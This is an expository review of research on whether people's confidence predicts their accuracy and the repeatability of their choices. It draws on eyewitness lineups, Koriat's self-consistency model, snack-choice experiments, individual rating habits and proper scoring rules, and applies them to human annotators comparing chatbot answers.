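In a photo lineup, a witness looks for the culprit among pictures of one suspect and several "fillers", whom the police know to be innocent. Mistaken witnesses contributed to over 70% of 349 American convictions that DNA tests later overturned. These witnesses were typically confident at trial, and courts in several states have since discouraged juries from relying on a witness's confidence.

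Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that the courts have overreacted. Earlier reviews found an average correlation of about 0.4 between confidence and accuracy among witnesses who picked someone. Wixted and Wells obtained the raw data from three of the experiments they covered, where the correlation averaged 0.37. Witnesses who picked the suspect were right 61% of the time at the lowest confidence and 97% at the highest. In 15 later experiments, accuracy was 64% when confidence was 0 to 20 on a 100-point scale, and 97% when it was 90 or more. Picking at random would usually have given 50%, because about half the lineups contained the culprit.

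The experiments approximated what Wixted and Wells call "pristine" conditions. Under these conditions, the lineup contains only one suspect, who doesn't stand out from the fillers. The officer in charge doesn't know which picture shows the suspect, and warns the witness that the culprit may not be in the lineup. The witness states her confidence immediately, at the first test of her memory.

The timing matters because other people can easily change a witness's confidence. Jennifer Thompson hesitated for nearly five minutes over a set of photographs before picking Ronald Cotton and saying, "I think this is the guy". After the police encouraged her, she became certain, and Cotton spent more than ten years in prison for a rape he did not commit. In experiments, a remark such as "Good, you identified the suspect" raises the confidence of mistaken witnesses by about one standard deviation. It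 also makes them remember being more confident from the start.

An unfair lineup makes confident identifications less accurate even when nobody says anything to the witness. In one experiment, the innocent suspect's picture was a slightly altered photograph of the culprit, and high-confidence identifications were right only about 70% of the time. In another, the culprit had a distinctive feature such as a black eye. High-confidence accuracy was about 86% in fair lineups, but about 66% when only the suspect had the feature. These witnesses had good reason to be confident, since the suspect's face matched their memory better than the others.

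Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Convicting with confidence?*, accept that initial confidence can be informative but object to ranking it above all other evidence about a witness. Wixted and Wells cite Garrett's research for their claim that most witnesses in the DNA cases had low confidence at first, but Garrett replies that the records don't support it. In 34 of the 161 trials for which he had records, witnesses testified that they had been unsure at first, but a full recording of the identification existed in only four cases. The critics also point out that a witness may see the suspect's picture in a newspaper or on Facebook before the police hold a lineup. And people who are poor at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident.

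Garrett's objection weakens the argument from past convictions but doesn't affect the experimental evidence. The result about poor face recognisers is a more serious problem for anyone judging an individual witness, because an average of 97% can include people whose certainty is a much less reliable sign of accuracy.

Newer data largely support the average. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) reanalyses an experiment by Ayala and colleagues in which 6,230 people saw a culprit from simulated distances of 10 to 210 feet. About 56% of the lineups contained the culprit. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

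| Stated confidence | People who picked a face | Right, among those who picked a suspect | Right, among all who picked a face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–60 | 1,676 | 83% | 35% |
| 70–80 | 986 | 92% | 56% |
| 90–100 | 1,148 | 98% | 81% |

The third column assumes that one in six picks from a lineup without the culprit would have fallen on the innocent suspect. It is the relevant column for a jury, because the police already know that a witness who picks a filler is wrong. The last column is closer to an annotator's situation, since nobody removes her obvious errors in advance. In that column, confidence separates right from wrong very well, but people who put their confidence at 90 or more were right only 81% of the time. By contrast, Wixted and Wells found almost perfect calibration in the 15 earlier experiments when they counted picks of fillers as errors.

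At greater distances, far fewer people expressed high confidence, but those who did were still highly accurate. Wixted and Mickes reach the same conclusion about real witnesses in Houston, though they had to estimate accuracy with a statistical model because nobody knows which suspects were guilty. They leave open whether the result holds when viewing conditions are extremely bad.

Two studies from 2026 give a more mixed picture. Töredi, Mansour and colleagues, in *Does Eyewitness Confidence Calibration Vary by Target Race?*, found that White participants' confidence was mostly better calibrated for White faces than for Asian ones. But the Asian lineups were also less fair, with about two plausible faces each compared with about four in the White lineups, which could explain some of the difference. *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* examined real cases in which the police showed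 the witness a single suspect. More confident identifications were associated with stronger independent evidence of guilt, but highly confident witnesses did no better than moderately confident ones.

One reason confidence doesn't always match accuracy may be that people judge a memory by how it feels. In *Does the Experience of Remembering Differentially Influence the Factual Accuracy of Recognition*, also from 2026, confidence depended more on the experience of remembering a photograph, including how vivid the memory was, than on whether the memory was correct.

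### Raising confidence without raising accuracy

Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, changed people's confidence while keeping their accuracy the same. Participants judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. In one condition 5% of the dots moved in the wrong direction, and in the other 15% did. The researchers adjusted the share moving in the correct direction so that people were equally accurate in both. The 15% condition therefore contained more evidence for the correct answer ("positive evidence") and more evidence against it.

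In the first experiment, with 28 people, the second display raised average confidence by 2.4 percentage points on a scale from 50% to 100%. Accuracy differed by only 0.6 points and response time by about 5 milliseconds, and statistical tests favoured no difference in either. Apparently people give more weight to evidence for their answer than to evidence against it when they judge how sure they are. The effect on confidence was small but appeared in all three experiments.

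Participants then saw more dots, which always moved in the correct direction, and could change their answer. Those whose confidence had risen more between the two conditions also had a larger drop in how often they changed their minds (a correlation of −0.69). A correlation across 28 people is weaker evidence than an average drop in the whole group would be, but the same pattern appeared in the other two experiments. In recordings from 25 people, brain activity after a confident choice tracked new evidence that supported the choice but mostly did not track evidence against it, which may explain the pattern.

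So confidence can rise without choices becoming more accurate, and it can make people hold on to their mistakes. Similarly, annotators might feel surer when comparing two long chatbot answers, each with many strengths and faults, than when comparing two short answers that are equally hard to tell apart. This is a guess, because the experiments used only moving dots, but a developer could test it by comparing confidence on long and short pairs with the same error rate.

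### Comparisons without a right answer

An annotator who chooses the kinder of two replies still has stronger evidence for some choices than for others, and her confidence may reflect that strength. She will probably be more confident about pairs where she sees a clear difference. The lessons about timing should also apply. If a developer shows her the majority's choice or a supervisor's comment before asking how sure she is, her answer will partly reflect what she has just learned.

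Chatbot answers can mislead in the same way as the lookalike suspect, for example when a fluent reply cites a study that does not exist. An annotator who does not check the reference may prefer that reply with high confidence, and so may her colleagues, since confidence tends to follow the popular answer even when it is wrong. Discarding low-confidence labels would leave these errors in the data.

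A developer can't assume that a calibration curve from factual test questions will apply to other kinds of judgment. Such curves shift with difficulty even among factual questions (the hard–easy effect), so an annotator who is well calibrated on drug doses may not be well calibrated on tone.

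## Does confidence predict whether people repeat their own choices?

Researchers can test a confidence report by asking the same person the same question again, even when the comparison has no right answer. If confidence tracks reliability, people should reverse the choices they were unsure of more often than those they were sure of. The psychologist Asher Koriat argues that when people feel confident, they are mainly sensing this kind of reliability, even if they believe they are judging whether they are right.

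### A model of where confidence comes from

*The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) starts from a result Koriat found in the 1970s. He showed people pairs of opposites from languages they did not know, such as "tuun" and "luk", and asked which word meant "deep" and which "shallow". People did somewhat better than chance, and they did better when they felt surer. They were right on 54% of the answers they called wild guesses and on 66% of those they rated as reasonably likely to be right. This was puzzling because they can't have been checking their answers against knowledge of the languages.

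Koriat explains this with the model introduced earlier, in which a person samples a few considerations, chooses the answer that most of them favour, and feels surer the more one-sided the sample is. The considerations may be facts, associations, images or hunches, and each favours one of the two answers. If she is asked again, she draws a different sample from the same pool, so her answer may change.

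Koriat assumes that people sample about seven considerations. Suppose 70% of the considerations in an annotator's pool favour answer A and 30% favour B. The table lists every way a sample of seven can split between A and B. Consistency is Koriat's index, 1 − √(pq), where p and q are the shares of the sample on each side. The last column is derived from the model, assuming the annotator's next sample is independent of this one.

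| Split of the seven | Samples that favour A | Samples that favour B | Consistency | Chance of the same choice next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–0 | 8.2% | 0.02% | 1.00 | 87% |
| 6–1 | 24.7% | 0.4% | 0.65 | 86% |
| 5–2 | 31.8% | 2.5% | 0.55 | 82% |
| 4–3 | 22.7% | 9.7% | 0.51 | 65% |
| All samples | 87.4% | 12.6% | | 78% |

She picks A 87% of the time, and when she does, an average of 74% of her sample supports the choice. When she picks B, an average of only 61% does. She should therefore feel more confident when she gives her usual answer, even if she doesn't know which answer that is.

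Confidence predicts repetition only indirectly. Once she has picked A, her chance of picking it again is 87% whether her first sample split 7–0 or 4–3, because the next sample is a fresh draw. On a single question, a 4–3 split predicts less repetition only because she picks B in 30% of such cases and will probably switch to A next time. Across many questions, a one-sided sample also suggests a one-sided pool. Her confidence is useful in both cases because no one can see the pool directly.

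Koriat (2024) still holds that when experimenters ask people how sure they are that a choice is correct, their confidence reflects how reliably they would make the same choice again, and only indirectly whether it is correct.

The basic model simplifies by giving every consideration the same weight, which Koriat calls a tentative assumption. An annotator who notices that answer B gives ten times the safe dose of a drug should prefer A even if her other six considerations favour B's style, but the model predicts that she will choose B. The index also does not account for sample size. A 15–6 split is as consistent as a 5–2 split, although it is much better evidence about the pool. Koriat finds that people are more confident when a question brings more material to mind, whichever answer that material supports, and suggests that this roughly adjusts confidence for sample size.

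Confidence also seems to depend on how easily people can think of reasons. In an experiment he cites, people who had to list four reasons for their answer were less confident than people who had to list one. Presumably the fourth reason was hard to find, and that difficulty lowered their confidence more than the extra reasons raised it.

### When the same question comes back

In Koriat's most intensive test, only three participants matched the same 84 pairs of foreign words 20 times, once a day where possible. All three were 2 to 6 percentage points more confident when they gave their more frequent answer. Their confidence in an answer on the first day also predicted how often they repeated it in the other 19 rounds, with a correlation of 0.82. That correlation is between averages at nine levels of confidence, and averaging removes most of the scatter, so confidence in a single answer would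 predict repetition much less well.

In a larger experiment, 41 people answered the same 105 general-knowledge questions in two sessions. They repeated 74% of the answers they had given with confidence below their own median, and 95% of those above it. So about five in six of the changed answers came from the less confident half. The difference is large, but general-knowledge questions make such a difference easier to find, because people know some of the answers and may also remember what they said before, which is why Koriat used foreign words for the study with 20 rounds.

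Koriat and colleagues studied personality questions, which have no correct answers. They gave 57 people 132 statements, such as "I hate to change my plans at the last minute", and asked whether each was true of them. People answered each statement five times, spread over two separate days at least two days apart. They repeated their first answer 83% of the time. For statements they always answered the same way, their average confidence was 78 on a scale from 0 to 100. When their answers to a statement varied, their average confidence was 68 for the more frequent answer and 58 for the rarer one, and every participant was more confident in the more frequent answer.

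Confidence in the first answer also predicted repetition. Each extra point of confidence raised the odds of repeating the answer by about 3%. At that rate, if a person has an 80% chance of repeating one answer, she has about an 88% chance of repeating another in which she is 20 points more confident. The model behind this estimate accounts for differences between people and between statements in how high the ratings tend to be.

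Koriat found the same pattern when people judged which of two irregular lines was longer (five times), gave their views on issues such as capital punishment (seven times), and responded to beliefs such as "Every problem has a solution" (six times). In all of these studies, people were already more confident in the first round about the answers they later repeated more often. The evidence that confidence predicts repetition is therefore broad, though most of it comes from one research group and from short, simple questions.

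### Confidence in the popular answer

If people with similar experience draw on similar pools of considerations, the answer one person usually gives will also be the one most people give. The model therefore predicts that people who give the popular answer will feel surer of it, even when it is wrong.

Koriat tested this with the 105 general-knowledge questions, many of which he picked because they mislead people. Average confidence was 71% for the more popular answer and 65% for the less popular one. On questions where nearly everyone agreed, the gap was about 20 points. The pattern was much the same among participants who knew a lot and those who knew little, so it isn't because well-informed people are both more confident and more likely to give the popular answer.

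He then separated the questions that most people got right from those that most people got wrong. Confidence and accuracy had a rank correlation of +0.47 on the first group, where people were surer of their correct answers, and −0.24 on the second, where they were surer of their mistakes. This would also explain the puzzle of the foreign words. People's hunches about the sounds were right slightly more often than not, so the guesses that most people shared, and felt surest of, also tended to be correct.

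The same thing happens within one person. In the tasks with lines and shapes, Koriat picked out the pairs that a participant got wrong on most of the five rounds. Participants were more confident when they made their usual mistake on these pairs than when they happened to be right, so neither their confidence nor how consistently they chose would have exposed the error.

The answers that participants kept in the second session were also more common among other people than the answers they changed. On average, 60% of the other participants had given the kept answers in the first session, compared with 50% for the answers that were later changed.

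People should share less of the pool in matters of taste. *Confidence in Personal Preferences* applied the model to everyday choices between two options. For preferences such as pen or pencil, Koriat and colleagues report a partial eta squared (the share of variation an effect accounts for, with other effects set aside) of 0.89 for agreement with one's own other choices and 0.14 for agreement with other people. But people still shared some of the pool. Even on the personality statements, average confidence was 76 when participants answered as the majority did and 72 when they did not.

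This suggests that when someone judges chatbot answers, her confidence about facts will predict both her own next choice and her colleagues' choices, while her confidence about tone will mainly predict her own. However, nobody in these experiments compared chatbot answers.

### Choosing between snacks

Economists and neuroscientists have mostly used snack foods to study confidence in preferences, because people choose more carefully when they will get to eat a snack they pick. In 2013, Benedetto De Martino and colleagues had hungry participants choose between pairs of snacks and rate their confidence in each choice. Participants also bid money for the snacks, under rules that made it best to bid what each was worth to them. They were more likely to choose the snack they bid more for when they were confident in the choice. People differed in how well their confidence distinguished choices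 that matched their bids from choices that didn't.

Later studies kept most of this design, including its definition of a good choice. In these studies, a "consistent" or "accurate" choice nearly always means that the person picked the food she had given the higher rating or bid when evaluating each food separately. *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* used this definition with 31 hungry participants. Six of the seven studies of snack choice and confidence in this section assess choices against ratings or bids.

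*Explicit representation of confidence informs future value-based decisions* (Folke, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2017) is the only food study that presented the same choice again. People were more likely to change their minds the second time when they had been less confident the first time. The effect was strongest in the people whose confidence reports were most accurate. This is the most direct evidence from the food studies that confidence predicts whether people repeat a choice, and it fits what Koriat found with questions. The first experiment had 28 participants.

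Agreement with ratings differs from repetition because ratings are also noisy. Suppose someone always picks tea over coffee, and their true values to her are 60 and 55. She rates each drink twice, and the experimenter averages the two ratings. If single ratings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 5 points, the averages will put tea first 84% of the time. If the standard deviation is 15 points, that falls to 63%, so her measured consistency drops even though she always makes the same choice.

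### Influences on confidence that do not affect the choice

*Sources of confidence in value-based choice* (Brus, Aebersold and colleagues, 2021) compared what influences choices with what influences confidence. The 33 participants rated 64 foods and were then unexpectedly asked to rate them all again. The gap between a food's two ratings showed how variable the participant's valuation of it was. Participants then made up to 240 choices between foods whose average ratings differed by 5 to 20% of the scale, and rated their confidence after each choice.

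The table gives the standardised effects. The columns come from different kinds of regression, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| | Choosing the higher-rated food | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Larger value difference | +0.28 | +0.05 |
| More variable ratings | −0.15 | +0.01 (not reliable) |
| Higher total value of the two foods | +0.01 (not reliable) | +0.28 |

Only the difference in value between the two foods affected both people's confidence and how closely their choices followed their ratings. When their ratings were variable, people followed them less closely but were no less confident. People were also more confident when choosing between two foods they loved than between two they disliked, though they followed their ratings no more closely. This second result resembles the finding by Rollwage and colleagues that people give more weight to evidence for their choice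 than to evidence against it, since a well-liked food has more in its favour. If the result carries over to annotation, people will be more confident when comparing two good answers than two bad ones, but their choices will be no more reliable.

To explain the first result, Brus and colleagues suggest that noise enters both when a person forms a value for each food and when she compares the two values, but that people notice only the noise in the comparison. They fitted a model that separates the two sources and found that confidence varied with noise in the comparison but not with noise in the values.

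The tea drinker example suggests another interpretation. Variable ratings are a less reliable standard for judging choices, so choices would seem to depart from them more often even if people would make the same choices every time. In that case, people had no reason to feel less sure. The model allows for noise in the ratings, but it still takes its values from them. Showing people the same pairs again would settle which interpretation is right, because their choices could be compared with each other instead of with the ratings.

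Across participants, those whose ratings were more variable made choices that followed their ratings less closely (a correlation of −0.53), but they were not reliably less confident (−0.22). With 33 people, the true value of the second correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.1, so people with more variable ratings may be somewhat less confident, but the data don't establish it.

### Certainty about each option

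People can also rate how sure they are of a single item's value before comparing it with anything. Researchers call this value certainty. If a low rating means that the value fluctuates, these ratings might predict which comparisons will be unreliable.

In the first experiment of *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making*, 26 people rated 200 snacks three times each and said after every rating how sure they were of it. The surer they were of a food's value, the less their three ratings varied, but the typical correlation was only −0.245. Chance probably weakens the correlation, because a variance based on three ratings is typically off by about as much as its own size. The limits of the scale may strengthen it, because people were surest about foods they loved or hated, and ratings near the end of a scale have less room to vary.

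In the second experiment, 44 people chose one snack from each of 100 pairs of similarly valued snacks. Their choices followed their ratings more closely when certainty was high. The slope of the choice curve was 0.077 per rating point for pairs below a person's median certainty and 0.119 for pairs above it. With foods 18 points apart, this means people would pick the higher-rated one 80% of the time when less certain and 89% when more certain. That difference would be useful if real, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.108).

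Certainty had a small but clearer effect on confidence in the choice, with a standardised coefficient of 0.07, compared with 0.28 for the value difference. The coefficient rose to 0.13 when the analysis used only certainty about the chosen food, while certainty about the rejected food had no reliable effect. Uncertainty about either food makes it equally hard to know which is better, so people seem to neglect their uncertainty about the food they reject.

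People also tended to choose the food whose value they were more certain of, whatever the values were. Frömer, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Considering What We Know and What We Don't Know*, argue that this holds only for good options. In their model, people combine what comes to mind about an item with an expectation of what items in that setting are usually worth, relying more on the expectation when they are unsure.

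Suppose the average snack is worth 50, and someone has the impression that two snacks are each worth 80. If she gives her impression a weight of 0.8 for the familiar snack and 0.4 for the unfamiliar one, and the remaining weight to the average, her estimates are 74 and 62, so she picks the familiar one. If her impression of both is 20, the estimates are 26 and 38, so she picks the unfamiliar one. The model predicts the same reversal for attention, and two experiments confirmed it. People were more likely to choose the item shown for longer when both options were good, and less likely when both were poor. Only the second experiment collected certainty ratings, and Frömer and colleagues report that certainty had the same effect. If so, certainty affects which option people pick, and an analyst who treats it purely as a measure of noise will misread some of these choices.

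*Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* (Lee, 2025) provides the clearest evidence against using value certainty to predict consistency. Forty-six people rated 300 snacks, then chose the best snack from each of 100 sets of three. They showed how unsure they were of a rating by widening a bar around it to cover the range in which the true value might lie. The next table shows how their choices and confidence changed with the gap between the two highest-rated snacks.

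| Gap between best and second-best, as a share of the scale | Chose the highest-rated snack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11% | 54% | 62 |
| 11–22% | 74% | 70 |
| 22–33% | 84% | 74 |

Confidence and consistency rose together, as in the studies with two options. The confidence scale ran from "not at all" to "absolutely", so a rating of 62 does not mean that someone expected to be right 62% of the time. Value certainty, or how sure people were of their ratings, predicted confidence (a coefficient of 0.13, p = 0.047) but not how consistently their choices followed those ratings (−0.02, p = 0.85).

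The link with confidence is itself weak, since a p-value of 0.047 is borderline and Lee tested certainty against five outcomes. The paper's discussion lists this link, along with the link with consistency, among the findings that did not replicate. The total value of the set had much the same effects as in Brus and colleagues' study. When the analysis included certainty, more attractive sets raised confidence but had no reliable effect on consistency. When it left certainty out, more attractive sets made choices slightly more consistent.

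Certainty ratings are not very repeatable, which is a problem for all these studies. In *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, Lee and Daunizeau (2020) had 123 people rate 108 sweet snacks twice. The two sets of value ratings correlated at 0.86, but the two sets of certainty ratings correlated at only 0.47. If the disagreement between the two sets of certainty ratings is all random error, a certainty rating can't correlate above 0.69 (the square root of 0.47) with anything, and a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.21. Averaging three certainty ratings per item would raise the repeatability to about 0.73.

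Such noise could hide a weak effect of certainty on consistency, but it probably doesn't explain Lee's result by itself, because the same certainty ratings clearly predicted how far people later revised their valuations. They also weakly predicted confidence.

### Preferences that change

The prediction that people are less likely to repeat choices they were unsure about assumes that their preferences stay the same between the two choices. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* reanalyses an experiment in which 30 people chose repeatedly among 60 snacks, and shows that how much they valued the snacks changed within a single session. When someone reverses a choice, her preference may have changed lastingly. Counting every reversal as choice noise would then overstate the noise, and a person who was rightly confident in her first choice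 could still choose differently later.

Choosing between two items can also strengthen a person's preference for the chosen one. Lee and Daunizeau asked one group to rate snacks before and after choosing between them. The chosen snacks gained an average of 5.0 points relative to the rejected ones. Part of this gain would appear even if choosing had no effect, because a person who accidentally rates a snack too low will tend both to choose it and to rate it higher next time. A second group therefore gave both ratings before choosing, and the snacks they later chose gained 2.6 points. The remaining 2.4 points are the effect of choosing.

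The traditional explanation for why people's ratings of the options move apart after a choice is that people justify the choice afterwards. Lee and Daunizeau think people refine their valuations while they are still deciding, and stop when they feel confident enough. As this account predicts, the ratings moved further apart when people were more confident, even for choices of the same difficulty.

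A person may find a confident choice easier to repeat partly because she came to like the chosen option more while choosing it, which complicates the evidence from repeated choices. Her confidence would then correctly predict her next choice but overstate how reliably she would have made the first one. This effect matters little for low-confidence choices, and researchers can ignore it if they only want to know which labels people would give again.

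### Confidence compared with value difference and response time

People are more confident when the options differ more in value and when they decide quickly, and in both cases they are also more likely to repeat their choices. An analyst who already has ratings and response times might therefore learn little from also asking about confidence.

Value ratings leave most of the variation in confidence unexplained. In the study by Lee and Daunizeau, value difference and value certainty together explained 22% of it. In Lee's study with three options, the ratings and certainty explained 32%. The rest could be extra information about the choice or noise in the confidence reports.

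Confidence appears to carry some information about choices beyond the measured value difference. Brus and colleagues fitted a choice model in which the factor that multiplies the value difference, the counterpart of precision, could rise or fall with confidence. They found that it rose, so for the same difference in ratings, people were more likely to choose the higher-rated food when they were more confident. The data of Folke and colleagues gave the same result.

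Confidence may add information about errors in the ratings rather than about noise. If two foods are 5 rating points apart but 20 points apart in their true value to a person, she will be both surer and more likely to choose the better one than if the true gap were also 5 points, even at the same level of noise.

Response time is harder to separate from confidence. Brus and colleagues also fitted a model to choices and response times together and estimated the same factor for each choice. Its correlation with confidence was 0.87 in their own data and 0.70 in the data of Folke and colleagues. But each estimate relied on very little data, just one choice and one response time, and the procedure also used the confidence reports. Much of the correlation may only reflect that people feel confident when they answer fast.

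Koriat and colleagues found that people were also more likely to repeat fast answers to personality questions, but they analyzed speed and confidence separately. Their results therefore don't show how much confidence would add to a prediction based on response time. Koriat thinks people use speed as one cue to judge how consistent their considerations are, which would make speed and confidence overlap heavily. But the average correlation between confidence and response time in the Confidence Database is only −0.24, so response time doesn't explain most of the variation in confidence there.

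A direct test would record the value difference, response time and confidence report for each choice, then present the same pair again some days later. It would check whether confidence improves the prediction of the second choice beyond what the other two measurements provide. Under the self-consistency model, confidence should help less as those measurements get better. In the worked example, an analyst who knew that 70% of the pool favoured A could predict the annotator's next choice just as well without her confidence report.

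Developers who collect comparisons of chatbot answers rarely have separate ratings of each answer from the same annotator, and the response times they record depend heavily on how long the answers take to read. A confidence report could therefore be their best available clue to which comparisons the annotator would reverse, even though it would be nearly redundant in a snack experiment.

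## Do different people mean the same thing by the same confidence rating?

An annotator is more likely to repeat the choices she is surer of. But developers collect labels from many annotators, so they also need to know whether one person's "very sure" means the same as another's.

### Personal habits in rating confidence

In *Individual consistency in the accuracy and distribution of confidence judgments* (2016), Ais, Zylberberg and colleagues had 23 people complete 11 sessions of perceptual tests, about 3,900 trials per person. In three of the four tasks, participants compared two tones or two visual patterns. In the fourth, they recalled one letter from a ring of twelve that flashed on the screen. After every answer, they clicked on a line running from "guessing" to "full certainty". The computer adjusted the difficulty of the three comparison tasks so that everyone was right about 75%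 of the time, so differences in average confidence on those tasks had little to do with accuracy.

Some people nearly always clicked near the "certain" end, others favoured two regions of the scale, and others spread their clicks widely around the middle. Each person's pattern on any one task was almost identical from day to day. A person's average confidence also carried over from one task to another, but their resolution did so only weakly.

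Ais and colleagues call these patterns a fingerprint. A statistical classifier matched a session to the right person 16% of the time using average confidence alone and 8% using resolution, compared with 4% for guessing. Combining four features of the ratings raised its accuracy to 37%. People's habits are therefore recognisable, but much less distinctive than real fingerprints.

The study found no significant relation between a person's average confidence and their resolution, but it could have missed a moderate one. The curves relating the two explained 22% of the variation on average, compared with about 9% expected by chance with so few people.

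Fox, McDonogh and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias*, measured average confidence with a smartphone game called Meta Mind, in which players steer a ship towards the icon with more dots. Among 110 people who played twice, typically two days apart, the agreement between their two averages was 0.86, far higher than the day-to-day agreement of the M-ratio. Among 3,410 volunteers, average confidence correlated with accuracy at only 0.05, but this correlation was bound to be low because the game adjusts its difficulty to each player, so accuracy varied little.

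Average confidence is related to temperament. In the same sample, people with more symptoms of anxiety and depression were less confident, and people with more compulsive symptoms were slightly more confident. Seow, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory*, found such biases in memory tasks as well as perceptual ones. Ais and colleagues report a correlation of 0.56 between confidence and optimism, but only 18 people took the optimism test, so the true value could be from about 0.1 to 0.8.

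People also differ in what makes them feel sure. In *Weighting Mean and Variability during Confidence Judgments*, de Gardelle and Mamassian (2015) showed people two kinds of moving dots. In the first kind, the average direction was easier to tell, but the dots' directions varied more than in the second. People were equally accurate on both, but some felt surer about the first kind and others about the second, and these preferences were still there a week later. When people judge the average of a sequence, their confidence mostly follows how likely they think they are to be right, but for about half of them it also depends on how precisely they think they know the average. An annotator might therefore be unusually confident about long answers but not about short ones.

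### Are more confident people more accurate?

Jin, Verhaeghen and Rahnev (2022), in *Across-subject correlation between confidence and accuracy*, combined 213 datasets from the Confidence Database, covering 9,132 people. Across people, the correlation between mean confidence and accuracy averaged 0.22. If both are roughly normally distributed, the more confident of two people taking the same test will also be more accurate about 57% of the time.

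The correlation was 0.35 for memory and 0.13 for perception. Jin and colleagues suspect that people have more practice at expressing doubt about memories than about faint images. The correlation for perception may also be lower because many perceptual experiments adjust the difficulty to each person, which removes most of the differences in accuracy between people that confidence could reflect.

A developer could correct for an annotator's overconfidence if it were the same on every task. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, tested this with 381 baseball fans, who predicted the winners of games, solved visual puzzles and guessed people's weights from photographs. After ten questions of each kind, they estimated how many they had got right. How much people overestimated their score on one task only weakly predicted how much they did on another, with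 an average correlation of 0.12. The correlation is low partly because a single estimate minus a score out of ten is a noisy measure. Even so, a correction that an annotator needs on factual questions may be wrong for her judgments of tone.

Li and colleagues found much more consistency in how narrowly people spread their estimates of other participants' scores across 11 sliders, with an average correlation of 0.68. They interpret this as a stable form of overprecision, but it may also reflect a habit of filling in sliders in a certain way.

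### The form changes the answer

Fox and colleagues had 52 people play the game Meta Mind and complete the traditional task it was based on, in which people judge which of two sunflowers has more seeds. Average confidence was 4.33 in the game and 3.80 in the traditional task. People were also more accurate in the game (74% compared with 70%), which may justify some of their higher confidence.

The correlation between people's average confidence in the two versions was 0.64, so the change of format didn't affect everyone equally. The published averages and spreads imply that about one person in five was less confident in the game, although the group was more confident on average. Subtracting the same amount from everyone's game ratings therefore wouldn't reproduce their ratings in the traditional task.

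How often people choose a confidence rating also depends on the other options offered. In *The relationship between confidence and accuracy with verbal and verbal + numeric confidence scales*, Tekin, Lin and Roediger (2018) showed 825 people videos of a laptop theft and asked them to find the thief in a lineup. Some could rate themselves only as "not sure at all" or "absolutely sure", while others could also choose "somewhat sure" or "very sure". By the published counts, people chose "absolutely sure" 54% of the time with two options and 11% of the time with four. The researchers assigned the scales at random, so the difference comes from the other options on the form.

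Tekin and colleagues emphasise that high confidence meant high accuracy on both scales. Of the people who picked a suspect and were "absolutely sure", about 91% were right on the two-option scale and 94% on the four-option scale. If filler picks also count as errors, the figures fall to 53% and 66%, though the 66% is based on only 32 picks. Adding numbers to the words made no difference to accuracy.

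Groups give similar results on shorter and longer confidence scales. In *The range of confidence scales does not affect the relationship between confidence and accuracy* (2017), Tekin and Roediger had students study lists of words and then recognise them among similar words. Four groups of 24 rated their confidence on scales with 4, 5, 20 or 100 points. After the researchers divided the longer scales into four bands, accuracy rose with confidence in much the same way on all four scales. But a group's average can stay the same even if its members use the scale very differently.

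Finer scales may leave more room for personal habits. Jin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 between people's average confidence and accuracy on scales with a fixed number of points, but only 0.08 on continuous scales. The two types of scale were used in different experiments, so some other difference between the experiments could be responsible. Very coarse scales can make a common measure of resolution look too high, as simulations in *New improved gamma* show.

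Confidence ratings in words are no more uniform across people than ratings in numbers. Ais and colleagues cite research in which people used different expressions, such as "likely" or "doubtful", for identical situations. David Budescu and colleagues reduced the resulting misunderstandings by translating each person's expressions into a common vocabulary. This method requires learning how each person uses those expressions.

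Li and colleagues also compared four ways of asking the same people how sure they were of a single estimate: a seven-point rating, a bet, a range and a set of probabilities. The average correlation between the answers was only 0.11, compared with 0.46 for simulated rational people with similar noise. An annotator who seems confident by one measure may therefore seem unsure by another.

The timing of the confidence rating has a smaller effect. In *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments* (2026), people were underconfident throughout, but about 5 percentage points less so when they gave their ratings after answering rather than before.

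### Paying for honest reports

People sometimes have a reason to misstate their confidence. *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making* notes that members of a group tend to raise their stated confidence to gain influence over a joint decision. Annotators could have a similar motive if they knew a developer discarded low-confidence labels.

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula that pays people the most, on average, when they report the probability they actually believe. The Brier score can be turned into one:

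payment = $1 × (1 − (f − c)²)

As before, f is the stated confidence, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an annotator thinks she has a 70% chance of being right.

| She reports | Payment if right | Payment if wrong | Average payment she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| 70% | $0.91 | $0.51 | $0.79 |
| 90% | $0.99 | $0.19 | $0.75 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.70 |

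She earns the most by reporting her true confidence, but exaggerating by 20 points costs her only 4 cents. A simpler formula that pays f dollars for a right answer and 1 − f dollars for a wrong one, where f is her reported confidence, would encourage exaggeration. If she were 70% sure, she would expect 58 cents from reporting 70% and 70 cents from claiming to be certain.

Her attitude to risk can distort her answer even under a proper scoring rule. Reporting 50% guarantees 75 cents, so a cautious person may report a number closer to 50% than her actual confidence. The bets in Li and colleagues' study point to the same problem. People could bet up to $1 that their estimate was close, and doubled their stake if it was. To maximise their average earnings, they should have bet everything if they thought success more likely than not, and nothing if they thought it less likely. Yet 146 of the 242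 participants bet an amount in between. Paying people in chances to win a fixed prize avoids this problem in theory, because they can then do no better than maximise their chance of winning.

There is little direct evidence here on whether payment improves calibration. In *Monetary Incentives Increase Metacognitive Confidence in Source Memory Performance in Patients With Schizophrenia*, participants who expressed their confidence as a wager were less confident in their false memories than those who used a rating scale (3.88 compared with 4.60). This difference is consistent with better calibration, but the two groups also used different scales, and the result may not apply to annotators.

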